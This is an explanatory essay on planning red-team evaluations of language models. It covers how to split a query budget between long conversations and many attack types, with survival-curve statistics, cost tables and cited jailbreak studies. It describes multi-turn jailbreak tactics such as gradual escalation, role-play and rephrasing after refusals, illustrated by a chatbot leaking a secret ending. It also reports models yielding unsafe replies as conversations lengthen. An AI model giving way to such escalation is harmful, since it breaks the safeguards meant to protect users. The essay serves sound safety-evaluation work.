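# Dividing a red-team query budget between long conversations and many different attacks

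## What a query budget buys and what it is meant to find out

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. A red team for a large language model consists of people, or other models working for them, who write messages meant to draw out harmful or forbidden replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, notes that red teamers, unlike benchmarks, can adapt their attempts to the system being tested. This flexibility makes results harder to reproduce. The report adds that the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all change the outcome. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a field with no consensus on scope or assessment criteria.

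Each round, meaning one message to the tested model and its reply, is one target call. Target calls cost money, so evaluators can afford only a limited number, which they have to divide between long conversations and many different attacks. The division affects both which failures they can find and the failure rate they report.

### Four ways to spend one more call

Suppose a bookshop's chatbot is instructed never to reveal how a certain detective novel ends. A tester asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot declines. The tester asks for a list of the suspects and gets one. The tester then asks which suspects appear in the sequel, and the chatbot says all of them except the gardener. When the tester asks why the gardener is missing, the chatbot replies that the gardener is in prison by then, which gives away the ending on the fourth turn. A turn is one exchange in a conversation, and the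 model can see the exchanges that came before it.

After the first refusal, the tester used the next call for another turn, but had three other options. The tester could have retried by asking the same question in a new conversation, since a model picks its words partly at random and may answer on the tenth try what it declined on the first. The other two options were a new attack type, such as asking for a film script of the last chapter, and a new scenario, which tests for a different forbidden behavior, such as reading out another customer's orders. Extra turns add depth, while new attack types and scenarios add breadth. A retry adds neither, but it gives the same attack another chance to work and improves the estimate of how often it does.

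*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds this choice into software for comparing multi-turn jailbreaks, which are attacks that get round a model's safety training over several exchanges. After each reply, a flow controller advances to the next turn, retries the current one, restarts from an earlier one or stops. The budget separately limits turns, retries, calls to the target and attack strategies.

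Some studies use nearly their whole query budget on long conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran 2,500 conversations of 51 replies each for every pairing of a model with a harmful opening request, or about 127,500 target calls per pairing. They used only two opening requests, so their results describe two scenarios in detail and don't cover any others.

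### Judges, success rates and survival curves

The judge that decides whether a reply counts as a failure may be a person, a second model or a simple text search. Judges can reasonably disagree. In the bookshop conversation, a strict judge would already count the third reply as a failure, which left out only the gardener.

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt within the stated budget produced a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the figure counts goals that attackers reached rather than attacks that worked. If each independent try at a scenario succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an ASR means little unless the evaluator states K.

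The judge's mistakes also affect the measured ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR for single tries as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. If the true rate is 1% and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, the expected ASR is 1.9%, nearly double the true rate. Long conversations make this worse because the judge can err on every turn. If its errors are independent, the same judge will flag at least one reply in about 40% of fifty-turn conversations in which every reply was safe.

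An ASR also omits when each failure happened. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to treat whether a conversation fails and when it fails as separate questions. Suppose the tester holds ten conversations with the bookshop chatbot, each capped at five turns. One fails at turn two. One ends without a failure after turn three because the connection drops. Two fail at turn four, and six reach the cap without failing.

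The hazard is the probability that a conversation fails at a given turn if it has not failed before. It is 1 in 10 at turn two and 2 in 8, or 25%, at turn four, when only eight conversations are still running. The survival curve gives the share still free of failure after each turn. The tester calculates it by multiplying the probabilities of not failing at each turn so far, which gives 90% after turn two and 90% × 75% = 67.5% after turn four. This is the Kaplan-Meier method, which *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies to agents over 20 steps.

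The dropped conversation and the six that reached the cap are censored, which means the tester knows only that their time to failure is longer than the time observed. A doctor knows the same about a patient who leaves a trial alive. Counting these conversations as safe would be a mistake. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) describes an unsafe reply that occurs once in a million generations, which a budget of ten generations per prompt will almost never reveal. In red teaming, the evaluator sets the cap and so decides where most of the censoring falls.

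### Equal calls, unequal cost

A budget of 10,000 target calls allows 10,000 single prompts, 1,000 conversations of ten turns or 200 conversations of fifty turns, if no conversation stops early. Which option finds the most failures depends on how the hazard (the chance of a failure at a given turn if none has occurred yet) changes from turn to turn.

To continue a conversation, the tester's software normally resends everything said so far. Developers charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word. If each exchange adds s tokens, the call at turn t sends roughly s × t tokens, and a conversation of T turns sends about s × T²/2 in total. *EfficientSkill* (2026) gives the same quadratic growth for agents that work in many steps. If the number of calls is fixed, however, doubling the length of each conversation halves the number of conversations, so the total input grows only in proportion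 to conversation length.

In the publicly shared chatbot conversations collected in *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a user message averages 135 tokens and a reply 1,115. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists prices for Claude Opus 5.5 of 4 dollars per million input tokens and 20 dollars per million output tokens. The table combines these figures, and each total includes 223 dollars for the 10,000 replies.

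| Split of 10,000 calls | Input tokens (millions) | Total without caching (US dollars) | Total with caching (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 single prompts | 1.35 | 228 | 228 |
| 1,000 ten-turn conversations | 57.6 | 453 | 289 |
| 200 fifty-turn conversations | 307.6 | 1,453 | 343 |

With caching, the developer's servers keep the processed form of text they have already read, and the developer charges less to reuse it. For this model, storing a token costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and rereading it costs a twentieth of that normal price. Caching reduces the cost of the fifty-turn split from more than six times that of the single prompts to 1.5 times. Shorter messages would reduce all of these numbers. The median user prompt in *ThoughtTrace* (2026) has 13 tokens and replies have around 561, though refusals are often shorter than that.

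How much caching saves depends on how quickly one request follows another. Anthropic's default cache lasts five minutes from the start of the last request that used it, so a human tester who thinks for ten minutes pays to store the whole history again. Automated runs save more. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) simulated near-ideal caching on 600 published runs of coding agents and found that 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache, and that ignoring this overstated the cost about sevenfold. Even with caching, the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost between runs.

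The rest of the work depends on how the evaluator sets up the test. If an attacking model writes each message based on the conversation so far, it also has to reread the history. A judge who scores every reply makes 10,000 decisions under any of the three splits, and reads far more text if each decision requires the full history. A judge who scores only finished conversations makes 200 decisions in the fifty-turn split, but each transcript is about 62,500 tokens, the length of a short novel, which is a lot for a person to read. Single prompts can also run in parallel, while each turn in a conversation has to wait for the previous one.

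### Three aims

Evaluators who want to find any failure can use the budget however they like. They can follow a promising lead, drop an unpromising one or change the attack halfway through. The result is a transcript showing that the failure can happen, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". The transcript is almost no help in estimating how often the failure happens, because the evaluators looked where they expected trouble.

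Comparing two models takes away most of that freedom. Both need the same scenarios, attack types, retries and turn cap, since ASR partly measures how much searching the attacker was allowed to do, as Zhang and colleagues found. The judge also has to err in the same way on both models, which equal overall accuracy does not guarantee. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's replies, but the expected scores are 60% and 46% because the judge overcounts the first model's failures and undercounts the second's.

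Estimating the chance of failure by a given turn, such as turn fifty, requires conversations that are allowed to run that long. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of conversations, not the number of calls. If the true rate is 10%, 200 independent conversations estimate it to within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 1,000 conversations the margin is about 2 points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.6. However, 10,000 single prompts would give that precision only for the failure rate at turn one.

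This last aim also limits how much the evaluator can adapt to results. The statistical guarantee that Davidov and colleagues prove allows the number of tries to depend on the prompt, but the evaluator has to fix that number before seeing any replies. Ending a conversation once it has failed does not bias the estimate. An evaluator trying to find failures should give extra turns to conversations that look close to failing, but doing so biases the estimate unless the analysis corrects for it. An evaluator who wants both to find failures and to estimate their rate is probably better off splitting the budget and keeping separate records for each purpose.

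The choice of scenarios matters in the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports over 95% reliability on long conversations that the company chose because the model was likely to fail on them. Such a set is useful for comparing versions of a model, but OpenAI cautions that error rates on its hard test sets do not represent average traffic. The clinicians who graded replies for the company agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, which limits how precise any of these rates can be.

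### Steered conversations and long ones

"By turn fifty" is still ambiguous, because the model could be talking to an adversary who picks each message to make a failure more likely, or to an ordinary user who keeps talking. A hazard measured against an adversary depends on both the model and the attacker, so a better attacker would raise it.

Salmani and Lewis tested the adversarial kind on three open models, with a second copy of each model playing a user who never gives up. The share of safe replies started at 85–100%, fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and reached 15–44% by the fifty-first. They call these points depths 11 and 101 because they count both sides' messages. Later in the conversations, the classifier tended to rate the simulated user's messages as safer, while the tested model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions make further ones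 more likely because they remain in the conversation history, but they are cautious about this explanation, since an innocent-looking follow-up can still pursue the original goal.

Long conversations can make a model behave worse even when no one is attacking it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT may correctly point a distressed person to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Using real users' conversations, *DelusionEval* (2026) found that longer context raised the rates of several chatbot behaviours linked to delusions. The topic also matters. In simulated conversations without any deliberate jailbreak, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that a model's internal activity drifted away from its usual assistant character during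 therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, but hardly at all during coding or writing help.

Users who push back without meaning to break anything fall between the two kinds. The simulated patients in *MedPRESS* (2026) pressed mistaken medical views over five turns, and the rate of unsafe agreement rose from 5.9% to 75.7%. But risk does not always increase with more turns. When users had said they would treat themselves, *TAF-MED* (2026) recorded unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies.

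The evaluator also needs to know how long ordinary users' conversations get. Most are short. Yan and colleagues report a median of 2 turns and a mean of 4.62, which suggests that a minority are much longer. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes customer-service traffic in which the median conversation has three user turns and the 95th percentile is ten. The customers simulated to represent that traffic talked for longer, with a median of six turns, but a hard cap ended conversations at eight turns, and a quarter reached it. The simulation therefore uses more calls than real customers would on a typical conversation, but never reaches the length of the longest 5% of real ones.

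## A worked example: splitting 10,000 calls three ways

An evaluator can split 10,000 calls into single prompts, ten-turn conversations or fifty-turn conversations. The best split depends on a hazard that the evaluator does not know before testing. Three hypothetical chatbots illustrate how much this matters. Their failure probabilities are invented, and so are the failure counts and risks calculated from them.

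Like the bookshop chatbot, each chatbot must keep the endings of novels secret, and each scenario is a different novel. The first chatbot gives the ending away with probability 0.001 at every turn, whatever the tester said before. For the second, the probability is 0.0002 times the turn number, so it rises from 0.0002 at the first turn to 0.01 at turn fifty. A chatbot might behave like this if every small concession made the next one more likely. The third never gives away the endings of 95% of its novels, but for the other 5% it gives the ending away with probability 0.3 at each turn.

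If h₁ is the hazard at turn one, h₂ the hazard at turn two and so on, the survival curve is

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ).

The chance of a failure by turn t is 1 − S(t), so n conversations with a turn cap of T produce n × (1 − S(T)) failures on average. For the third chatbot, this calculation applies only to the vulnerable novels, and the rest produce no failures. The table assumes that the judge makes no mistakes, that every conversation is about a different novel, and that the evaluator ends a conversation at its first failure without using the leftover calls elsewhere.

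| Constructed chatbot | Failures, 10,000 × 1 | Failures, 1,000 × 10 | Failures, 200 × 50 | True risk by turn 50 | Risk extrapolated from single prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Rising hazard | 2 | 11 | 45 | 22.6% | 1.0% |
| Mixed scenarios | 150 | 49 | 10 | 5.0% | 53% |

For the last column, the evaluator takes the failure rate of single prompts, h, assumes that every later turn is equally risky, and calculates 1 − (1 − h)⁵⁰. The result is correct for the first chatbot, more than twenty times too low for the second and about ten times too high for the third.

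### Constant hazard

With the first chatbot, a conversation that has survived 49 turns is as likely to fail on the next turn as a new conversation is on its first. Lindqvist (2005), in *About the Exponential Distribution, Poisson Process, Total Time on Test*, calls such a lifetime "memoryless". Every call therefore has the same chance of causing a failure, and all three splits produce about 10 failures. The fifty-turn split produces slightly fewer (9.8) only because conversations that fail early leave some calls unspent.

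The splits are also equally precise. With about 10 failures, the standard error is roughly a third of the estimate, so each split gives a fifty-turn risk of 4.9%, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points.

Statisticians have worked this out for machines and laboratory animals. Epstein and Sobel (1953), in *Life Testing*, showed that for certain distributions of lifetimes, an estimate from the first r failures among n animals is just as accurate as one from watching r animals until all have failed. In the standard case, where the hazard is constant, the evidence about it consists of the number of failures and the total time on test, which is the running time of all the units added together. Samaniego and Chong (1999), in *On the Performance of Weibull Life Tests Based on Exponential Life Testing*, explain that the number of units then affects only how long the test lasts. In one of their examples,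 an engineer has to decide whether a machine's mean lifetime is 1,000 hours or 500, with a 10% chance of error either way. This takes 15 failures or at most 10,305 hours of total running time, whether 15 machines share those hours or 150.

For a chatbot, target calls take the place of machine hours. An evaluator who knew that the hazard was constant could choose single prompts, which use the fewest calls per attempt.

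### Rising hazard

The second chatbot is dangerous mainly in long conversations, and single prompts reveal almost none of that danger. They produce 2 failures on average, and about one time in seven they produce none. The fifty-turn conversations produce 45 failures with the same number of calls.

Ten-turn conversations partly solve the problem. They produce 11 failures, and an evaluator who divides these by the number of turns and assumes a constant hazard would estimate the fifty-turn risk at 5.3%, still less than a quarter of the true risk. About three of the failures come in the first five turns and eight in the last five, which weakly suggests that the hazard rises, but a constant hazard would produce a split at least that lopsided towards the later turns about one time in nine.

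Suppose the evaluator acts on the hint anyway and fits a hazard that rises in a straight line. This gives the right answer, but only because the hazard keeps rising after turn ten. If it had levelled off at 0.002 from turn ten, the true risk by turn fifty would have been 8.7%. The ten-turn conversations would have looked the same in either case, so running more of them can't show which is right.

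Reliability engineers have met the same problem. Samaniego and Chong report calculations by Zelen and Dannemiller from 1961 for a test of 28 machines that stops at the fourteenth failure. The engineer assumes a constant hazard and allows a 10% chance of mistakenly accepting machines with a mean lifetime of 500 hours when the requirement is 1,000. If the hazard rises with the square root of the machine's age, that chance is 46%, and if it rises with the square of the age, it is 98.5%. The second chatbot's hazard, which rises in proportion to the turn number, lies between these two. The test accepts too many bad machines because it stops before the survivors reach the ages at which they would fail quickly. The same method worked reasonably well when the engineers ran every machine until it failed.

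### Falling hazard from mixed scenarios

The third chatbot fails on 1.5% of single prompts, because 5% of novels are vulnerable and each vulnerable novel fails 30% of the time. Sending one prompt about each of 10,000 different novels would not distinguish it from a chatbot that fails 1.5% of the time on every novel. But the risk of failure within fifty turns is 5% for the third chatbot and 53% for the other.

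Longer conversations do separate them. The pooled hazard, meaning the hazard across all conversations still running, is 1.07% at turn two, 0.37% at turn five and 0.06% at turn ten. It falls because conversations about vulnerable novels fail early and leave the sample, so almost all of the survivors are about novels that were never at risk. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the chatbot becomes more careful as a conversation goes on, when the fortieth message about a vulnerable novel is as likely to cause a failure as the first.

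When each scenario's own hazard is constant, the pooled hazard falls from one turn to the next by the variance of the hazard among the conversations still running, divided by the share of them that survive the turn. At turn one the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.3² = 0.0043 and 98.5% survive, so the pooled hazard falls by 0.43 percentage points, from 1.5% to 1.07%. A variance can't be negative, so mixing scenarios can't raise the pooled hazard from one turn to the next. *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models* (2026) proves the corresponding theorem in continuous time for pools of home loans, where the borrowers most likely to repay early do so first.

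The effect has misled people in several fields. Pooled records from a fleet of jet airplanes suggested that their air-conditioning systems became less likely to fail over time. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of a 1963 paper, traced this to differences between airplanes, each of which had its own constant hazard. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. The rate could fall without any individual changing if some were reformed from the start and others were incorrigible. In their numerical example, 80% of a population has a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest a constant hazard of 0.01. The pooled hazard starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 after 75 units of time.

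Mixing can also hide an increase in danger. Vaupel and Yashin combine a group whose hazard rises steadily with a small group that is immune, and the pooled hazard first rises and then falls. They suggest that divorce rates, which peak after a few years of marriage, might follow this pattern even if no marriage became more secure. So if the hazard peaks at turn eight and then declines, an evaluator can't assume that the danger has passed for the scenarios that can still fail.

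The best split for the third chatbot depends on the evaluator's aim. Single prompts find the most vulnerable novels, exposing 150, although they miss 70% of the vulnerable novels they test. Ten-turn conversations are best for estimating the fifty-turn risk. About 97% of the failures that will ever happen have happened by turn ten, and 1,000 conversations measure the share that fail by then to within 1.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The 200 fifty-turn conversations measure the risk directly, but only to within 3 points.

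Designers of clinical trials face a similar choice between recruiting more patients and following each patient for longer. *Cost-Effective Designs for Trials with Discrete-Time Survival Endpoints* (Jozwiak and Moerbeek, 2012) found that the best design depends most on the cost of a new patient relative to another measurement and on the shape of the survival curve. *Optimal treatment allocation for placebo-treatment comparisons in trials with discrete-time survival endpoints* (Moerbeek and Wong, 2015) showed that fewer time periods are more efficient when many events come early in a trial. Neither result helps an evaluator who doesn't yet know the shape of the survival curve.

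### Retries against new scenarios

So far every conversation has used a different novel. An evaluator could make several attempts at each novel, which saves the work of finding and checking new ones, but attempts at the same novel tend to end the same way. Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same novel. If r is 0, the outcome of the first attempt doesn't help predict the second, so a retry is as informative as an attempt at a new novel. If r is 1, all attempts at a novel have the same outcome, so retries add no information.

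Survey designers have the same problem when they interview several households in one village, because neighbours resemble one another. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a United Nations handbook on household surveys, give the standard correction. With m interviews per village, or m attempts per scenario, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for the same number of unrelated observations by a factor of

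1 + (m − 1)r.

This factor is the design effect, and dividing the number of attempts by it gives the effective sample size. If r = 0.5, ten attempts at one scenario have a design effect of 5.5, so they count as 1.8 independent attempts. No number of retries can make one scenario count for more than 1/r independent attempts, which is 2 in this case. If r were 0.1, the 2,500 conversations that Salmani and Lewis held for each opening request would count for no more than ten observations in an average over scenarios.

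The best number of attempts also depends on prices. If a new scenario costs Cₛ and each attempt costs Cₐ, then a scenario with m attempts costs Cₛ + mCₐ. For a fixed budget, the variance of the average is proportional to this cost multiplied by the design effect and divided by m. Multiplied out, the expression has one term that falls as m grows, Cₛ(1 − r)/m, and one that rises, mCₐr. The variance is smallest where these two are equal:

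m = √[(Cₛ/Cₐ) × (1 − r)/r].

If a scenario uses twice as much of the budget as an attempt, this gives 1.4 attempts per scenario at r = 0.5 and 4.2 at r = 0.1. The next table shows what a budget equivalent to 10,000 single prompts covers when scenarios also draw on it at that rate. Its numbers are also constructed.

| Attempts per scenario | Scenarios | Effective sample size if r = 0.5 | Effective sample size if r = 0.1 |
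|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 3,333 | 4,545 |
| 4 | 1,667 | 2,667 | 5,128 |
| 10 | 833 | 1,515 | 4,386 |

At r = 0.5, one and two attempts are equally good, and ten waste more than half the budget. At r = 0.1, anything from two to ten is better than one. Kalton and colleagues caution that the formula's cost model is oversimplified, since real costs vary from place to place. Red-team costs vary even more. A scenario that a specialist has to write might cost as much as 200 calls, and the optimum under the formula would then be about 14 attempts at r = 0.5.

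Measured correlations tend to be high, at least outside red teaming. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. If adding a problem used none of the budget beyond the runs themselves, running each problem once would have been best. Repeats became worthwhile only when adding a problem used as much of the budget as more than about 3.5 runs. The models ran at a low temperature, which makes replies less random, so Zhou and colleagues do not assume the result holds at higher temperatures.

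Retries reduce the variance more when the correlation is lower. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through an example in which the probability of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, which corresponds to r = 1/3. A second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third. More answers can cut it by at most two thirds in total, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

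The same limit applies when an automated judge rates the same answer repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt and found that ten ratings of one answer were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the figure from 1.116 to 1.123.

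Retries are more useful when the evaluator wants to know how often one particular scenario fails, because new scenarios don't help with that. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates for a single prompt settle after roughly 20 to 50 samples. The design effect applies to the average failure rate per attempt, not to the ASR, which rises with every retry.

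Scenarios that look different can still be near-copies of each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared two ways of drawing 100 mathematics problems from a benchmark that contains many variants of each question template. The standard deviation of a model's score across draws was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten variants of each of ten templates. Ten rewordings of one harmful request probably behave more like ten attempts at one scenario than like ten scenarios. Qiu also found that widening the confidence intervals by the square root of the design effect worked well for single attempts, but less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, which is the same kind of quantity as an ASR. For that quantity, the widened 95% intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time in the most concentrated design.

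Long conversations weaken the case for retries, for two reasons. First, a scenario that uses as much of the budget as two calls uses twice as much as a single-prompt attempt but only a fifth as much as a ten-turn conversation. At r = 0.1, the best number of attempts per scenario therefore drops from 4.2 for single prompts to 1.3 for ten-turn conversations. Second, r can grow with conversation length. For the third chatbot, r is 0.29 for single prompts, because a vulnerable novel often survives one question, and 0.97 for ten-turn conversations, because a vulnerable novel almost never survives ten. Repeating a ten-turn conversation about the same novel would then waste nearly all of the calls it used.

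### A pilot of long conversations

The best conversation length and number of repeats depend on quantities that the evaluator has to estimate first, so a natural solution is to test in two stages. Suppose the evaluator spends 2,000 of the 10,000 calls on a pilot of 40 fifty-turn conversations, each on a different scenario, and keeps 8,000 for the main test. For the constructed chatbots, the pilot would look like this.

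| Constructed chatbot | Expected failures in the pilot | Timing of the failures | Best use of the other 8,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2 | Spread evenly over 50 turns | Whichever split is cheapest |
| Rising hazard | 9 | 72% after turn 25 | 160 more fifty-turn conversations |
| Mixed scenarios | 2 | 97% by turn ten | 800 ten-turn conversations |

The rising hazard is easy to recognize because nine failures that mostly come late are hard to explain in any other way. The evaluator would then continue with fifty-turn conversations, for a total of 200, enough to measure the 22.6% risk to within about 6 percentage points. With mixed scenarios, switching to ten turns gives a total of 840 conversations that reach turn ten. This is enough to measure the failure rate at turn ten to within 1.5 points, half the margin with 200 long conversations.

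Telling a constant hazard from mixed scenarios is harder because either chatbot fails only about twice in the pilot. The timing of the failures helps tell them apart. When there are exactly two, both come within the first ten turns 94% of the time for the mixed chatbot and 4% of the time for the constant one. But either chatbot has a 13% chance of producing no failures in the pilot.

The evaluator can get more evidence with few extra queries by repeating the scenarios that failed. A second fifty-turn conversation about the same novel has a 4.9% chance of failing if the hazard is constant, but is practically certain to fail if the scenarios are mixed, after 3.3 turns on average. The evaluator can also use these repeats to estimate r. If p is the overall failure rate for attempts of a given length and q is the failure rate when repeating scenarios that failed once, then r = (q − p)/(1 − p).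 For single prompts to the mixed chatbot, p is 0.015 and q is 0.3, which gives the 0.29 above.

A pilot with nine failures is too small to estimate a separate hazard for each of the fifty turns. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal designs for discrete-time survival models with competing risks*, warn that such estimates become unstable when there are many more time intervals than events, and recommend modeling the hazard as a smooth curve with few parameters. This pilot may only have enough data to compare the early, middle and late turns.

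Pilots have helped evaluators divide other kinds of test budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used a pilot of 30 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, to guide the choice between more questions, more wordings of the prompt and more repeats. The resulting plan roughly halved the error by adding new questions first and new wordings only when the questions ran out. Results from earlier models can sometimes replace a pilot. Qiu used ten earlier systems' scores on a programming benchmark to predict the effect of drawing tasks from fewer software projects. The predictions were within 3% for a typical new system in all but the most concentrated design, and scores from three earlier systems worked nearly as well. An evaluator who tests each new version of a chatbot could try using the previous version's hazard curve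 in place of a pilot, though a change in safety training might alter the curve's shape.

The main weakness of the two-stage design is that the pilot can be wrong about the turns that the main test then skips. After a typical pilot on the mixed chatbot, the evidence that conversations are safe beyond turn ten is 38 conversations that ran for another 40 turns each, or 1,520 turns, without a failure. A late hazard of 0.001 would produce no failures in that many turns about one time in five, and it would add nearly 4 percentage points to the fifty-turn risk. An evaluator whose pilot shows too many late failures will run more long conversations and discover the mistake, but one whose pilot shows too few will stop testing late turns and miss it. Reserving 1,000 of the remaining calls for twenty more fifty-turn conversations, whatever the pilot shows, would reduce this bias without losing much precision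 at turn ten.

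## Do single-prompt scores predict failures in dialogue?

Long conversations use many queries, so an evaluator comparing several models might test them only on single prompts and hope that the safest model on that test is also the safest in dialogue. This works if the models rank in roughly the same order on both tests, even if their failure rates differ.

### Fifteen models tested both ways

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared the single-prompt and dialogue rankings of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in total. Their dialogue test used 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, and the attacker could respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, adopting a persona or escalating more slowly. They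 calculated ASR as a share of attacks, not of scenarios.

The ASR ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% on single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in dialogue. The table lists nine of the models, starting with the safest on single prompts. The other six had dialogue ASRs between 12% and 17%.

| Model | ASR, single prompts | ASR, dialogue | Place among these nine in dialogue (1 = safest) |
|---|---|---|---|
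| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 7 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 9 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | 5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | 6 |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest ASR of all 15 models on single prompts and the lowest in dialogue. GPT-5.4 had a lower ASR than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts but a higher one in dialogue, so a buyer's choice between them would depend on the test. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.40 for these nine models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Single-prompt scores had some predictive value, since all five Claude models stayed below 4% on single prompts and below 17% in dialogue. But GPT-5.4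 also stayed below 4% on single prompts, and a quarter of the dialogue attacks on it succeeded.

The dialogue figures are less precise than the number of attacks suggests. Each model faced about 466 attacks in about 97 conversations, and attacks in the same conversation probably tend to end the same way. Conley and Chang calculate their margins of error as if every attack were independent, which gives GPT-5.4 a margin of about 4 percentage points either way. If outcomes within a conversation had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 2.9 and the margin nearly 7 points. GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite would still be clearly different at that margin, but the seven models between 11% and 17% could not be reliably ranked.

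All three Nova models failed much less often in dialogue than on single prompts, and extra turns cannot explain the difference. If each dialogue had opened with one of the single prompts, pursued the same goal and counted as a failure when any reply failed, the dialogue ASR would have been at least as high as the single-prompt ASR. The two tests must therefore differ in goals, attacks or scoring, as well as in length. The single prompts rely on templates such as impersonation and paraphrase, while the dialogues use strategies such as role-play and gradual escalation, so a model may be weak against one set of attacks and strong against the other.

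The study's cleanest comparison is between Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and with reasoning off, since the model is otherwise the same. Turning reasoning on reduced the attack success rate from 34% to 24% on single prompts and from 88% to 43% in dialogue. An evaluator who tested only single prompts would have seen a modest benefit and missed that reasoning cut failures in dialogue by about half.

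Conley and Chang do not report how many turns the dialogue attacks took, so it is unclear whether the two tests used equal numbers of calls. They did if the dialogue attacks averaged 4.3 turns. Conley and Chang also do not describe the judge. They took the success labels from Cisco's existing test data without rechecking them.

Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. In its summary of the study, it argues that if no model withstands repeated attacks, security has to come from outside the model, for instance from guardrails and monitoring, and it says the findings inform its product AI Defense. The numbers may still be right, but outsiders can't easily check them without the turn counts and the judge. Cisco's earlier *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested eight open models and found dialogue ASRs two to ten times as high as single-prompt ASRs. A range this wide is little help in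 predicting one rate from the other.

### The same goals in one message or several

Similar comparisons go back at least to 2024, when Li, Han and colleagues at the data and evaluation company Scale AI published *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Human testers who could hold long conversations succeeded on more than 70% of harmful requests, against defences where automated single-prompt attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time. The comparison changed both the attacker and the number of turns, and it did not equalize calls or working time. It also did not show how well the same people would have done with one message each, or how well an automated attacker would have done with thirty turns.

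*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares scripted dialogues with single-prompt attacks on the same harmful goals. The benchmark contains 10,389 dialogues of two to six turns, covering 2,665 goals. A model trained to write single-prompt attacks supplied the prompts for comparison. The dialogues succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single prompts worked worst, six-turn dialogues raised the attack success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

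Much of this advantage may come from how Song and colleagues chose the dialogues. They generated candidates with models they had trained for the purpose, tested them on four open models, and accepted a new dialogue only if it succeeded in at least 75% of model-judge pairs. They do not describe a similar filter for the single prompts. Attacks that have passed such a filter will usually succeed more often than unfiltered ones, even if the number of turns makes no difference.

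A smaller test in the same paper avoids this problem. Song and colleagues took 50 new harmful requests from another dataset and had their trained models turn them into dialogues, including some longer than any in the benchmark.

| Tested model | Original single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
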